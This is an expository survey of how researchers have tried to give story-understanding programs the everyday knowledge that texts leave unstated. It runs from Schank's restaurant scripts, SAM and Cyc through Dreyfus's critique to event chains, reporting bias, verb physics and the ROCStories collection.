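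Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition requires a system to have an internal structure that people can describe in terms of meaning and that systematically affects its behavior. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Davies denied that neural networks meet this definition. Budding's argument is compatible with Collins's view about groups, since a model might have a suitable internal structure and still have learned the wrong conventions or outdated ones.

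*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins mistakes evidence of people interacting with one another for evidence of knowledge that a group possesses as a whole. If that is correct, the only thing a machine lacks may be enough of the right interactions.

Collins has never ruled out a change. In his reply to Lowney's review of the book, he said only that collective knowledge can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee". More recently, he allowed that a model able to understand speech and recognize objects might go through something equivalent to early childhood. He and Thorne add that the model would need to hear the right people in a suitable order, as a child does, and not just a lot of talk.

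The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at how well models do. Collins and Thorne attribute many of the sudden improvements to people writing more down or correcting the models by hand. A critic can give the same explanation for almost any success on a topic that somebody has written about. A better test would use conventions that a community follows but has never written down.

### Stories and cooperation among the Agta

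People may learn their society's norms partly from the stories they hear growing up, as well as from taking part in its life. In *Cooperation and the Evolution of Hunter-Gatherer Storytelling* (2017), Daniel Smith and colleagues looked for signs of this among the Agta, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering in the Philippines. In one Agta story, the male sun and the female moon fight over who should light the sky. They prove equally strong and agree that one will shine by day and the other by night. A listener could easily take this to mean that men and women are equals or that people ought to share, though neither idea is stated in the story. The team also examined 89 stories from seven hunter-gatherer societies and found that about 70 percent dealt with social behavior.

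The researchers then asked nearly 300 people in 18 Agta camps to name the best storytellers, and had people divide rice between themselves and others in their camp. People gave away more rice in camps with a larger share of good storytellers. Good storytellers were also popular choices as campmates, and had about 0.5 more children on average than other people.

The link between storytelling and generosity is a correlation across a small number of camps. Stories may have made people more generous, but generous camps may also attract good storytellers or be more pleasant places to listen to stories. The researchers measured people's reputations as storytellers, not which stories each person had heard or what they learned from them. The content of the stories makes it reasonable to guess that people learned from them, but does not show that they did.

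### Two experiments with children

An experimenter can get around this problem by deciding who hears which story. Kang Lee and colleagues did so in *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), with 268 children aged three to seven. Each child played a game of guessing what a hidden toy was. The experimenter asked the child not to peek, left the room, came back, read a story, and then asked whether the child had peeked.

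Children who had peeked were more likely to admit it after hearing how the young George Washington owned up to damaging his father's cherry tree than after hearing "The Tortoise and the Hare", which is not about lying. "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" are both about lying, but neither produced more confessions than "The Tortoise and the Hare".

Washington's father praises him for telling the truth, while Pinocchio's nose grows when he lies and the boy who cried wolf gets no help when a wolf comes. The researchers suspected that this contrast explained why the stories had different effects, so they rewrote the Washington story to emphasize the bad results of lying. The rewritten version, like the other two stories, had no detectable effect.

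This experiment is much better evidence of cause than the Agta study. It is weaker evidence that stories teach unstated norms, because the father in the successful version says aloud that honesty is good. Many of the children presumably already knew that they should not lie. The story seems to have made them more willing to act on that norm, at least for the next few minutes, but the experiment could not show whether they were still more honest a week later.

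For *Do Storybooks with Anthropomorphized Animal Characters Promote Prosocial Behaviors in Young Children?* (2018), Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea gave 96 four- to six-year-olds stickers and a chance to share them with another child, once before the children heard a book and once after. Some heard a story about a raccoon who learns to share, some heard the same story with human characters, and the rest heard a book about seeds. Sharing went up among children who heard the human version and went down in the other two groups.

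The raccoon story was less effective even though it had the same plot and lesson about sharing as the story with human characters. Children seem to have had trouble applying to themselves what an animal in clothes had learned. Among those who heard the raccoon story, the ones who thought of such animals as more like people also shared more, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The study had only about 32 children per book and a single session, so the advantage of human characters needs confirming in larger groups. The raccoon might also have more effect on children who hear about him every night.

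## Programs given the missing knowledge by hand, 1972 to the 1990s

Even a four-year-old who hears a story about sharing already knows a lot about stickers and other children. Computers in the early 1970s had no such knowledge, so the first researchers who wanted programs to follow stories had to write it in by hand.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, Charniak (1972) asked how a reader can answer a question about a story when the story doesn't state the answer. In one of his examples, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him, "Those paints make your picture look funny." Most readers see at once that she hopes Jack will give up the paints so she can have them. To see this, they need to know that people lose interest in things that don't work well, and that someone who wants a thing may criticize it to get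 it.

Marvin Minsky, who supervised the thesis, made the problem famous with a story in which Jack invites a girl to his birthday party. She wonders whether he would like a kite, then goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Readers conclude that she can't buy the kite, although nothing in the story mentions a present, a shop or money. They have to know that guests bring presents, that presents usually cost money, that children keep coins in piggy banks, and that coins rattle.

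Charniak supplied such facts with small pieces of program called demons. Permanent routines held general knowledge about each concept and could start demons in the background when the concept came up in a story. Each demon checked later sentences for one pattern and added a missing fact if it found a match. A mention of a party could start a demon that checks for anything a guest might give, so that the kite counts as a possible present. A mention of a present could start another that checks for signs of money, and the silent piggy bank would trigger it. In *27.1 DEMONS*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky describes two demons that work in opposite directions. One checks whether a rejected present is returned to the shop, and the other checks for signs of a rejection when somebody returns a present.

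Charniak did not settle how many demons to start or when to stop them. With too few, the program misses connections, and with too many, it finds connections that aren't there. Each new subject also needed its own routines and demons. *Infants in Children Stories*, a follow-up to the thesis, supplied them for stories about babies. Charniak assumed that another program had already turned the English sentences into a formal notation.

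### The restaurant script

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale noticed that many of these facts come in bundles. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, proposed the script as a way to store everything a program needs for one mundane situation. They gave the idea its full form in a 1977 book, and Bower and his colleagues soon found evidence that people hold scripts too. The restaurant script has these parts:

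| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scenes | Entering, ordering, eating, leaving |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and the owner has more |

Each scene consists of smaller actions. The ordering scene runs from picking up the menu to the cook preparing the food. One action in each scene is central and occurs in nearly every version of it, so a customer may wait for a table or walk straight to one but has to order something. A script can also have several tracks for different versions of the situation. Customers at a hamburger chain order and pay, as they do in an expensive restaurant, but they do both before they sit down.

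The script's entry conditions and results let a program add facts from before and after the meal. If a story says only that John ate at a restaurant, the program can add that he arrived hungry and left with less money.

### A lobster dinner, step by step

The Yale group built this script into a program called SAM, for Script Applier Mechanism. Lehnert's 1975 paper *What Makes SAM Run?* describes how the program handled a deliberately dull story. John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. The waiter comes, and John orders lobster. He gets quick service, gives a large tip, and leaves. The story doesn't mention him eating or paying.

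1. SAM translates the first sentence into a notation that reduces verbs to a few basic acts, such as a change of place or a change of owner. "Went into", "walked into" and "came into" all become the same act.
2. It compares the result with the patterns in its scripts. A person moving into a restaurant fits the restaurant script, so SAM loads that script and puts John in the role of customer.
3. It matches each further sentence to a later pattern in the script and fills more roles as it goes. The lobster becomes the meal, and the hostess becomes the person who hands out menus.
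4. Where the story jumps from one matched event to a later one, SAM fills the gap with the events that the script marks as the default. Between the order and the service, the waiter speaks to the cook and the cook prepares the lobster. Between the service and the tip, John eats and then asks for the bill.
5. The finished product is a chain of events in which each makes the next one possible, with the stated and unstated events side by side.

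SAM answered questions from this chain, so it mattered little whether the story had stated the event. It replied "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "John" when asked who paid. It answered questions about why something happened by using a ranking of goals inside the script, in which getting a menu serves ordering. It therefore explained that the hostess gave John the menu so that he could order.

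When the researchers asked SAM whether the waiter had given John a menu, just "no" would have been correct, but SAM added that the hostess had given it to him. Lehnert's rule for such additions was to "take variation over expectation". Under this rule, questioners don't ask about what is expected, just as storytellers leave it out. The script guarantees that a customer gets a menu, so a person who asks about it probably wants to know who brought it.

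Scripts also included paths for common problems. In another of SAM's stories, John's hamburger arrives burnt and he leaves. When asked whether John paid, SAM answered that he had not, because he was angry about the hamburger. Neither this story nor the lobster story mentions the bill, but SAM inferred payment only in the lobster story. A learner that only counted how often stories mention payment would have treated the two alike. SAM could distinguish them because a programmer had anticipated bad food and written down what an annoyed customer does.

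The restaurant script represented a visit as an exchange of food for money, and SAM used it to predict what a story would report next. After John ordered, SAM predicted that the story would mention cooking, eating or paying before it mentioned leaving. In effect, the script encoded a descriptive norm, because SAM would have made the same prediction if customers usually paid but nobody minded when one left without paying.

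### Plans for situations without a script

Routine covers only part of life, and Schank and Abelson admit in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, that nobody could give a program every script that stories might need. They imagine one script for what to do when a teacher announces a grade of B and another for when a policeman stops a driver for speeding. People who are often in these situations may well have such scripts, but others can still work out what the characters in a story are doing by asking what the characters want and how they might get it.

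Schank and Abelson described general plans that serve many goals. To use something, a person has to find out where it is, get near it, gain control of it, prepare it and then use it. In one of their two-sentence examples, a woman called Willa is hungry and takes out the Michelin guide. No restaurant appears in the story, and few people have a script for hunger and guidebooks. The two sentences still make sense together because hunger gives Willa the goal of eating, the first step towards that goal is finding out where there is food, and the Michelin guide lists restaurants.

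Robert Wilensky turned this approach into a program called PAM, for Plan Applier Mechanism. For each new event, PAM looked for a goal that the event might serve, first among the goals it had already found and then among new ones it could infer. In one of its stories, John needs money, gets a gun and walks into a liquor store. PAM connected the gun with a plan to threaten somebody, and the threat with the need for money, so it explained the visit as a robbery. It used general knowledge about threats and possessions, which would apply equally well to a story about a stolen bicycle.

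This is close to the later constructionist theory, which holds that human readers keep asking why characters act as they do. But the flexibility meant that almost any action could belong to dozens of plans, whereas a script gives a program only a few events to consider next. John might have wanted to sell the gun to the owner of the store, and a program that explores every such possibility soon has more explanations than it can handle.

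### Where the programs broke down

SAM's designers mostly wrote its stories to suit its scripts. Gerald DeJong's FRUMP, another Yale program of the late 1970s, read real reports from a news agency. It had several dozen "sketchy scripts", each listing only the important facts about one kind of event. For an earthquake, these would be the place, the strength and the death toll. FRUMP skimmed a report for these facts and ignored the rest, which made it fast but left it little information for choosing a script.

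FRUMP's most famous mistake concerned a report that the death of the Pope had shaken the world, which it is supposed to have summarized as an earthquake with one death. The wording of the report and summary varies between retellings, so the anecdote is poor evidence of what the program printed. But it does illustrate a real weakness. A word like "shake" could activate a script, and the program had no wider knowledge of popes or metaphors to rule that script out.

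Literal language can also activate the wrong script. A story might open on a street with a bank, a supermarket and a tailor's shop. If mentioning each place activated its script, the program would expect the hero to cash a check, buy groceries and have a suit altered.

Writing scripts by hand also took a lot of work. The version of SAM that handled its longest stories had three regular scripts, for buses, subways and restaurants. The restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters, yet it had no track for hamburger chains. It described what middle-class Americans expect in a restaurant, and would have misled SAM about restaurants with other customs, much as American wedding customs misled readers of the letter from India. SAM could also follow only one main character at a time, so it could not represent a cook making lasagna while a wine steward poured the wine.

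Departures from routine were another problem, though SAM did well with those its designers had foreseen. In its longest story, which had nine sentences, a thief picks John's pocket on the subway and John can't pay for his lasagna. SAM detected that he lacked the money a restaurant visit requires, traced this to the theft, and accepted that he had to wash dishes. The story took about eight minutes of computing time and produced a chain of 56 main events.

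Lehnert described cases that no script covered. In one, a waiter drops John's hamburger on the way from the kitchen, and John eats it. Most people, asked why, would guess that he hadn't seen it fall. To make that guess, a program has to detect that its expectation has failed and work out which assumption to give up, in this case that John knew what the waiter knew. It also has to recognize what counts as odd. In a steak house, smoke from a barbecue pit is normal, but smoke from the wall isn't. Lehnert regarded the general problem as far from solved.

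In 1976 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a harder test based on a newspaper report. Robbers had pushed a furniture salesman down an elevator shaft and tried to crush him with the elevator, but he survived by lying flat at the bottom. McCarthy wanted a program to work out who had the money at the end, whether the salesman wanted to be crushed, and what would have happened if he had not lain flat. A child could answer these questions easily, but no program could at the end of the 1990s.

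Many of the researchers had left the field by then. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, Lehnert recalls her teachers telling her that programs must learn to walk before they could run. She later told her own students the same, with growing unease because nothing had improved after 15 years. She moved on to programs that extract the place, victims and attackers from news reports about terrorism. She judged that these programs understood terrorism about as well as SAM had understood restaurants, but were far better at handling text that nobody had prepared for them.

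### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that more scripts would not solve the problem. He attacked the attempt to put human understanding into rules in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, and later in the decade he criticized the restaurant script. He argued that if a program could answer Schank's questions but not whether the waitress walked to the table forwards or backwards, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear, then its correct answers were tricks and it had understood nothing about restaurants.

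Dreyfus mainly argued that a programmer could type in facts, such as that people walk forwards and eat with their mouths, but would never finish, because a fact helps only somebody who can already tell when it applies. For example, Maya's lunch suggests that the rule that diners pay for what they order needs an exception for soup that arrives cold. But gazpacho is supposed to be cold, and a diner who complains after emptying the bowl has a weaker case than one who complains after the first spoonful. Each correction requires a judgment about what matters, and a program that works only from stated facts would need more facts to make that judgment.

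Dreyfus believed that people escape this regress because they don't start from facts. They have bodies, want things, and have practiced dealing with the world since birth, so they usually see what matters without consulting a rule. Polanyi and Collins, despite their differences, would both find this idea familiar.

The argument makes it hard to believe that a list of facts could be complete. It is weaker evidence about how many facts a useful program needs, since that depends on what people ask of the program. But human readers can answer almost any question about ordinary life, and none of the Yale programs came close to doing that.

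### Schank's revision: remembering what went wrong

Schank gave up the idea of scripts as fixed, separate packages in his 1982 book *Dynamic Memory*, partly because readers in the experiments by Bower and his colleagues had confused visits to the doctor with visits to the dentist, which separate scripts could not explain. He instead built routines from smaller shared pieces, so that visits to a doctor, a dentist and a lawyer could all use the same waiting room scene.

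He also wanted memory to change with experience. People in a familiar situation expect certain things, and when an expectation fails, they store the episode at the point where it failed. For example, a diner who has to pay before the food arrives stores that surprise with the expectation about paying. If the same thing happens somewhere else, the diner remembers the first episode and can work out a more general rule from the two.

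Such remindings can cross from one subject to another. In Schank's best-known example, a man complained that his wife never cooked his steak as rare as he liked it. This reminded his friend of a barber in England who wouldn't cut his hair as short as he wanted. In both cases, someone asked for an extreme version of a service and the provider thought the request too extreme to follow.

In *Tell Me a Story* (1990), Schank argued that people understand a new story largely by finding an old one in memory that resembles it. This gave stories a much larger role than they had in SAM, which used a story only to fill the slots of an existing script. Schank's argument also fits Bruner's view that a story worth telling breaks with a script, since people store the broken expectations. A program built this way could in principle acquire part of its background knowledge from what it read, but programmers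 had to write its first expectations before any could fail.

### Cyc: writing it all down

Douglas Lenat took the opposite course. He thought that if programs failed because they had too little knowledge, people should write out the rest. He began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later ran it as a company. His team took sentences from encyclopedias and newspapers and asked what the writers had assumed readers already knew. One of his examples paired the statements that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened. To connect them, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive, that he heard the news, and that dead people feel no sadness. Lenat wanted Cyc to contain facts like these, which encyclopedias seldom mention.

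The team wrote the facts in a formal logical language and grouped them into contexts, so that the statement "vampires exist" could be true in *Dracula* but false in the real Transylvania. This partly answered Dreyfus, because the program could keep track of where a statement held. He could reply that choosing the right context for a new situation takes the same kind of judgment he said rules could not supply.

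Lenat expected that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to read ordinary text and learn the rest mostly by itself, but it never reached that point. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had taken roughly 2,000 person-years of work and held tens of millions of statements, and people were still adding to it by hand. Companies and government agencies used it for particular jobs, such as searching medical records, but its developer kept most of the collection private, and outsiders had little chance to test how much everyday knowledge it covered.

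Cyc clearly missed Lenat's forecast, but it is less clear that this proved Dreyfus right, since a program can have the necessary facts and still fail because it can't parse an English sentence or find the relevant facts quickly enough. Smaller collections took less work to build but didn't solve these problems. *ThoughtTreasure* (Mueller, 2003) describes one with around 100,000 pieces of common sense attached to 55,000 English and French words and phrases. The collection stored some of this knowledge as grids and other structures instead of logical statements, and one of its uses was understanding stories.

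### Taking conclusions back

Stories often mislead readers on purpose, so a program has to be able to withdraw details it has filled in. In ordinary logic, a new fact cannot cancel a conclusion that follows from the old ones. Since the late 1970s, researchers have developed non-monotonic logics, in which conclusions hold unless something contradicts them.

Diakidoy, Kakas and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Story Comprehension*, applied this to a story about a hunter called Papa Joe. He aims at a turkey and pulls the trigger, then opens his shotgun and finds no bullets in it. He loads it, aims and pulls the trigger again, while a bird in a nearby tree goes on chirping, undisturbed.

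Their program had one rule that aiming at something and pulling the trigger fires the gun at it, and another that whatever the gun fires at dies, so after the first shot it concluded that the turkey was dead. The chamber then turned out to be empty. By default, the program assumed that things stay as they are, so the gun had probably been empty earlier too. A stronger rule, that an unloaded gun does not fire, overrode the first one, and the program now reported that the turkey was alive. For the second shot, it reasoned backwards from the bird's chirping. Loud noises make birds stop chirping, and the gun in the story was always loud, so the gun had not fired.

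Most human readers changed their minds about the first turkey in the same way. A few said all along that both turkeys were alive, perhaps because they know that hunters in stories rarely succeed on the first try. The program had no rule about how stories usually go, so it could not have reached their answer in that way.

The result depends heavily on which facts the researchers wrote down. They point out that a rule under which pulling the trigger empties the gun would have blocked the inference that the gun had been empty before the first shot. Many people would accept that rule for a gun with one bullet. As Dreyfus would have expected, adding a true and ordinary fact could therefore have kept the program from reaching the right answer, unless somebody also added a reason to set that fact aside in this case.

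A person also had to supply nearly everything else. Diakidov and colleagues asked readers to think aloud and turned the knowledge the readers mentioned into rules by hand. They assumed that some other program would translate the English. In future, they hoped to get the everyday knowledge from resources such as Cyc or extract it automatically from web text.

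## Mining text for what it does not say, and asking people instead, 2008 to 2021

Several years earlier, Chambers and Jurafsky (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, had tried to extract everyday knowledge like that in the Yale scripts from newspapers, without anybody writing it by hand. Their program read about a million news stories from 1994 to 2004. In each story it followed one person or thing, the protagonist, and recorded each verb involving the protagonist and the grammatical role the protagonist played, so "X pushed somebody" and "somebody pushed X" counted as different events. They assumed that events with the same protagonist tend to belong together, so with enough text the program could learn that the person who gets pushed is the one who falls. They called a set of such events, partly sorted by time, a narrative event chain.

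Two events may share a protagonist often only because one of them is very common. To allow for this, the program used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two events, and P(a, b) is the probability that they share a protagonist. If the events are unrelated, the fraction is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0. A positive score means the events occur together more often than chance predicts.

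As an example with invented counts, suppose the news stories have 10,000 protagonists, of whom 100 order a meal. (The real program counted pairs of events instead of protagonists, but the idea is the same.) The last column uses base-2 logarithms.

| Other event | Protagonists who do it | Who also order a meal | Expected by chance | PMI with ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X complains | 200 | 10 | 2 | 2.3 |
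| X says something | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| X pays | 200 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Complaining gets a high score and saying something gets none, although five times as many diners say something. In the last row, the program would treat ordering a meal as making payment less likely, because news reporters mention people who pay fines and ransoms but seldom people who pay for lunch.

To extend a chain, the program scored each candidate event against every event already in the chain and added up the scores. For someone who had pleaded, admitted something and been convicted, it ranked being sentenced first, with being paroled, fired and fined further down.

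Chambers and Jurafsky tested the program with a task they called the narrative cloze. They took a chain of events from a real news story, removed one, and had the program rank all the events it had learned as candidates to fill the gap. In one example, a football player called McCann throws two interceptions, somebody pulls him aside and tells him he will start, and he completes his next passes. If the throwing event is removed, the program has to predict it from the other four.

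In 740 such tests from 69 news stories, the program ranked the missing verb 1,160th on average out of about 9,000. A simpler program, which counted verbs that appeared in the same story regardless of whom they were about, ranked it 1,826th. Following a protagonist clearly helped, though the right answer was still usually far down the list. Chambers and Jurafsky meant the test only for comparing programs and did not claim that people could solve it.

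A second program put the events in order. Given the true order of a chain and a shuffled one, it picked the true order 75 percent of the time, and 89 percent of the time for chains with at least ten ordered pairs of events.

The finished chains reflected what newspapers cover. A chain about criminal prosecution came out very well, but one about employment also included being born, graduating and dying, because the program had learned about many people's careers from their obituaries.

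### A test that rewarded guessing "said"

Other researchers adopted the narrative cloze as the standard test of whether a program had learned scripts. Pichotta and Mooney (2014), in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events*, showed that a program could do well on it while ignoring the story. A baseline that always suggested the most frequent events in the training data had the missing event among its top ten suggestions 29.7 percent of the time, against 28.2 percent for an improved version of the event chain method. Their own model, which kept track of everyone involved in an event, reached 33.6 percent.

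In *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015) found that the original PMI method did much worse than a simple frequency baseline on nearly 18,000 tests. On average, the baseline ranked the missing event 400th and PMI ranked it 1,115th. A small language model did best, ranking it about 290th. Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models were the better way to learn scripts or the test did not measure script knowledge.

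Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, blamed changes made to the test since 2008. He and Jurafsky had picked out the chains by hand and counted each event once. Later researchers extracted the chains automatically and kept every repetition. One of the resulting chains had ten events, of which five were "X said". Always guessing "said" would get half of these right, but only one in six if repeated events were counted once. Forms of "said" made up a fifth of the later test data.

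Chambers reran the methods on the automatic version of the test. The missing event was among PMI's top 50 suggestions only 3.8 percent of the time, but this rose to 39.1 percent when he removed rare events from its list. The frequency baseline scored 33.8 percent. In one test about a soccer match, the baseline suggested "said", "have" and "had", while PMI suggested "scored", "beat" and "missed". PMI's suggestions are plainly closer to a script for a match, even when they are wrong. The baseline did well because the later test was poor, so its success doesn't show that event chains contained no knowledge.

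Pichotta and Mooney pointed out a more basic problem, which returning to the hand-made test would not solve. The cloze test can only remove an event that the writer stated, and writers seldom state the most obvious ones. A program could therefore do very well on the test without being able to infer, as SAM did, that John ate his lobster.

Newspapers also contain few accounts of ordinary restaurant visits. *Learning to predict script events from domain specific text* (2015) applied the same methods to the restaurant script, using stories from the website Dinners from Hell. People had written about these dinners because something went wrong, as Bruner would have predicted.

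Even with better sources, counting which events occur together doesn't show why they do. In *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge* (2020), Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme argued that a script needs causes as well as correlations. For example, obituaries often mention both graduating and dying, but neither causes the other.

### How far text departs from the world

Programs that learned general facts from text often relied on the assumption that claims people write more often are more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) checked this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

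| Phrase | Count | Compared with | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | exhaled | 168,985 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |
| his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 |

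A learner that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would infer that most people lack a spleen, that races have more winners than losers, and that people breathe in about six times as often as they breathe out. It would also rate planes as more dangerous than motorcycles, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles.

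Some of these counts are weaker evidence than they seem. "It was late" usually refers to the time of day, and a writer can mention inhaling drugs or smoke without mentioning exhaling. Gordon and Van Durme therefore also used KNEXT, a program that parses whole sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may be late". KNEXT produced that claim 31,168 times, and the claim that a person may be on time only 14 times. But it produced more claims about breathing (41,215) than about murdering (16,890), reversing the order of the earlier counts, at least partly because it discarded mentions of murder that named no victim. The bias is still enormous by either method, since people breathe about 20,000 times a day and very few ever commit murder.

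The same problem can affect facts that people enter by hand. Lenat told a journalist that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its knowledge base were famous.

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what people write down:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. Following Grice's maxim of quantity, nobody writes that they paid for a book and then owned it.
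2. People mention what they value even if it is unsurprising. A report on a forest fire gives the number of homes lost but not the number of chipmunks.
3. People leave out trivial things even if they are unusual, such as a scratch on somebody's left arm.
4. The bias differs between kinds of writing. Sports pages exaggerate the share of life taken up by sports, and other sections have other preferences.
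5. Some basic knowledge never gets stated in text at all, because people are born with it or learn it from physical experience before they can talk.

The first four hypotheses describe distortions that a learner might correct if it knew enough about the writers, as in the example of the 1,000 restaurant visits. The fifth is more serious because it concerns facts that writers never state, and a count of zero leaves nothing to correct. Gordon and Van Durme's examples include that an object can't be in two places at once, that people can't walk through walls, and that people do things for reasons.

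The two researchers gave examples for these hypotheses but did not test them. The fifth is probably worded too strongly, since people with too much to do often write that they can't be in two places at once, and writers of ghost stories specify who can walk through walls. Still, probably few people other than psychologists who study babies would write that a cup keeps its shape while nobody is looking at it.

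Gordon and Van Durme also pointed out that a distorted picture is sometimes more useful than an accurate one. If a reader learns that John is a person, it helps little to infer that he has skin cells, though he certainly does. It is more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere, which are also things people write about.

Reporting bias remained a standard explanation for why scripts are hard to learn from text. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021) still cited it in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, which tested whether large language models had learned scripts anyway.

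### Traces of what people take for granted

A writer may leave a fact unstated but write sentences that make sense only if it is true. Gordon and Van Durme listed several kinds of sentences in which a program could look for such facts.

A presupposition is something a writer treats as already agreed. Somebody who writes "Both my legs hurt" is complaining of pain, but by using "both" they also assume that they have two legs. Somebody who writes "I forgot the money to buy groceries" likewise assumes that people buy groceries with money.

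Sentences about failed expectations are another source of unstated knowledge. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break," the word "but" marks the outcome as an exception, so a program can infer that dropped glasses often break. "Left without paying" in Maya's story similarly suggests that people are expected to pay before they leave.

Writers tend to mention what is unusual, so someone who says that a tree had no branches suggests that most trees have them. This kind of clue is weaker, because "Molly handed me a blue pencil" shows only that pencils are not always blue, not that many are yellow.

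Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, used failed expectations to learn how often people do ordinary things. Nobody writes that Bob hasn't slept in two hours, but somebody may well write that he hasn't slept in two days. This suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day. The program searched newspapers, blogs, novels and encyclopedia articles for three kinds of phrase:

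- Failed expectations, such as "hasn't slept in two days", which suggest that people do something at least that often.
- Reports of the last or next time, such as "took a shower yesterday". People who shower daily don't write that they took a shower last year, so these phrases limit how rare an activity can be.
- Explicit frequencies, such as "every week" or "his daily bread".

Each kind of phrase pointed to one of five frequencies, from hourly to yearly, and the program chose between the two with the most support. Because people exaggerate, for example by saying they haven't slept in weeks, it chose the more frequent one when the two were far apart.

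Two judges rated 200 of the program's claims on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, about halfway between leaning towards agreement and being unsure. When the program answered "daily" for everything, the averages were 3.06 and 3.51. The method recovered some information that few writers would state outright, but not very reliably. The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities it had marked as irregular could reasonably count as regular.

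A rule that never fails can leave a trace of this kind only in fiction, jokes or hypothetical remarks.

### What verbs imply about objects

Verbs can imply unstated facts about the things they relate, even when a text describes an ordinary event. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *VERB PHYSICS*, observed that hardly anyone writes "my house is bigger than me", but that "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. Likewise, a person who throws an object is usually bigger and heavier than the object, and slower than it while it is in the air.

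Forbes and Choi wanted a program to learn what a verb implies about the things it connects, such as whether x is bigger than y in "x threw y". It would learn this together with how particular objects compare, such as whether a person is bigger than a basketball. They covered size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed, using 3,656 pairs of objects and 100 common verbs in 813 sentence patterns.

1. They asked paid workers online to compare the objects in each pair and the blanks in each pattern. They kept only answers on which at least two out of three workers agreed.
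2. They built a network with one point for every unknown comparison. If people often write about somebody throwing a basketball, the program links the point for "x threw y" to the point for a person and a basketball, which encourages the two to take the same answer.
3. They added links between similar verbs and similar objects, so that an answer about throwing also counts as some evidence about tossing.
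4. They gave the program a small share of the workers' answers. It passed probabilities back and forth along the links to work out the rest, and the researchers compared the results with answers they had held back.

Random guessing among "bigger", "smaller" and "about the same" would be right a third of the time. The strongest competing method used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. That method was right 66 percent of the time on both verbs and objects, while the network was right 75 percent of the time on verbs and 70 percent on objects.

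The improvement depended on how many human answers the network received. To predict verbs, it had the workers' answers for 5 percent of the verb patterns and 20 percent of the object pairs. When it had answers for only 5 percent of the object pairs, its accuracy on verbs fell to 65 percent, slightly below that of the embeddings. The program could use text to extend people's answers to new cases, but the links were of little use without enough answers to start from.

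The gain also varied with the kind of comparison. For verbs, accuracy on size rose from 55 to 74 percent, while on speed the network did no better than always giving the most common answer. Some questions had no single answer. One worker completed the pattern "stopped y with z" with a fly and a jar, and two others thought of a car and its brake. In the first case z is heavier than y, and in the second it is much lighter.

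### Asking people for stories

If programs need human answers to get started, researchers can ask people for more of them. How they ask matters, as Bower and his colleagues had found when they asked students for boring stories and got interesting ones. For *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) wanted stories about everyday life simple enough for a program to learn from. News contained too little everyday life, and personal blogs rambled. Mostafazadeh and colleagues let people write about whatever they liked, while other groups asked many people to describe the same situation, and some used the results to build plot graphs.

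ROCStories is a collection of 49,255 stories written by 932 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each story had to have five short sentences, be realistic, have a clear beginning and end, and contain nothing irrelevant. The instructions included a story about a puppy who challenges a kitten to a basketball game as an unacceptable example, and the same story about Bill and Sam as an acceptable one. Workers earned an average of 26 cents per story, and one worker wrote 3,057 stories, about 6 percent of the collection.

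These stories contain far more ordinary life than newspapers do, but they still leave out what everybody knows. A limit of five short sentences and a ban on irrelevant detail almost force writers to follow Grice's maxim. In one story, Tom takes his girlfriend to a carnival, wins her stuffed bears, and gets down on one knee in front of the Ferris wheel. The writer does not explain that kneeling is a customary way to propose marriage.

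People can fill these gaps easily. The researchers shuffled the sentences of 50 randomly chosen stories and asked five workers to put each one back in order. For 43 of the stories, most workers restored the original order.

To find out whether programs could fill the gaps too, the researchers made the Story Cloze Test. They showed workers the first four sentences of a story and asked for one right and one wrong ending. Both endings had to mention a character from the story and make sense on their own. Three other workers then checked every ending, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 cases where all three agreed, which is partly why people score 100 percent on the test.

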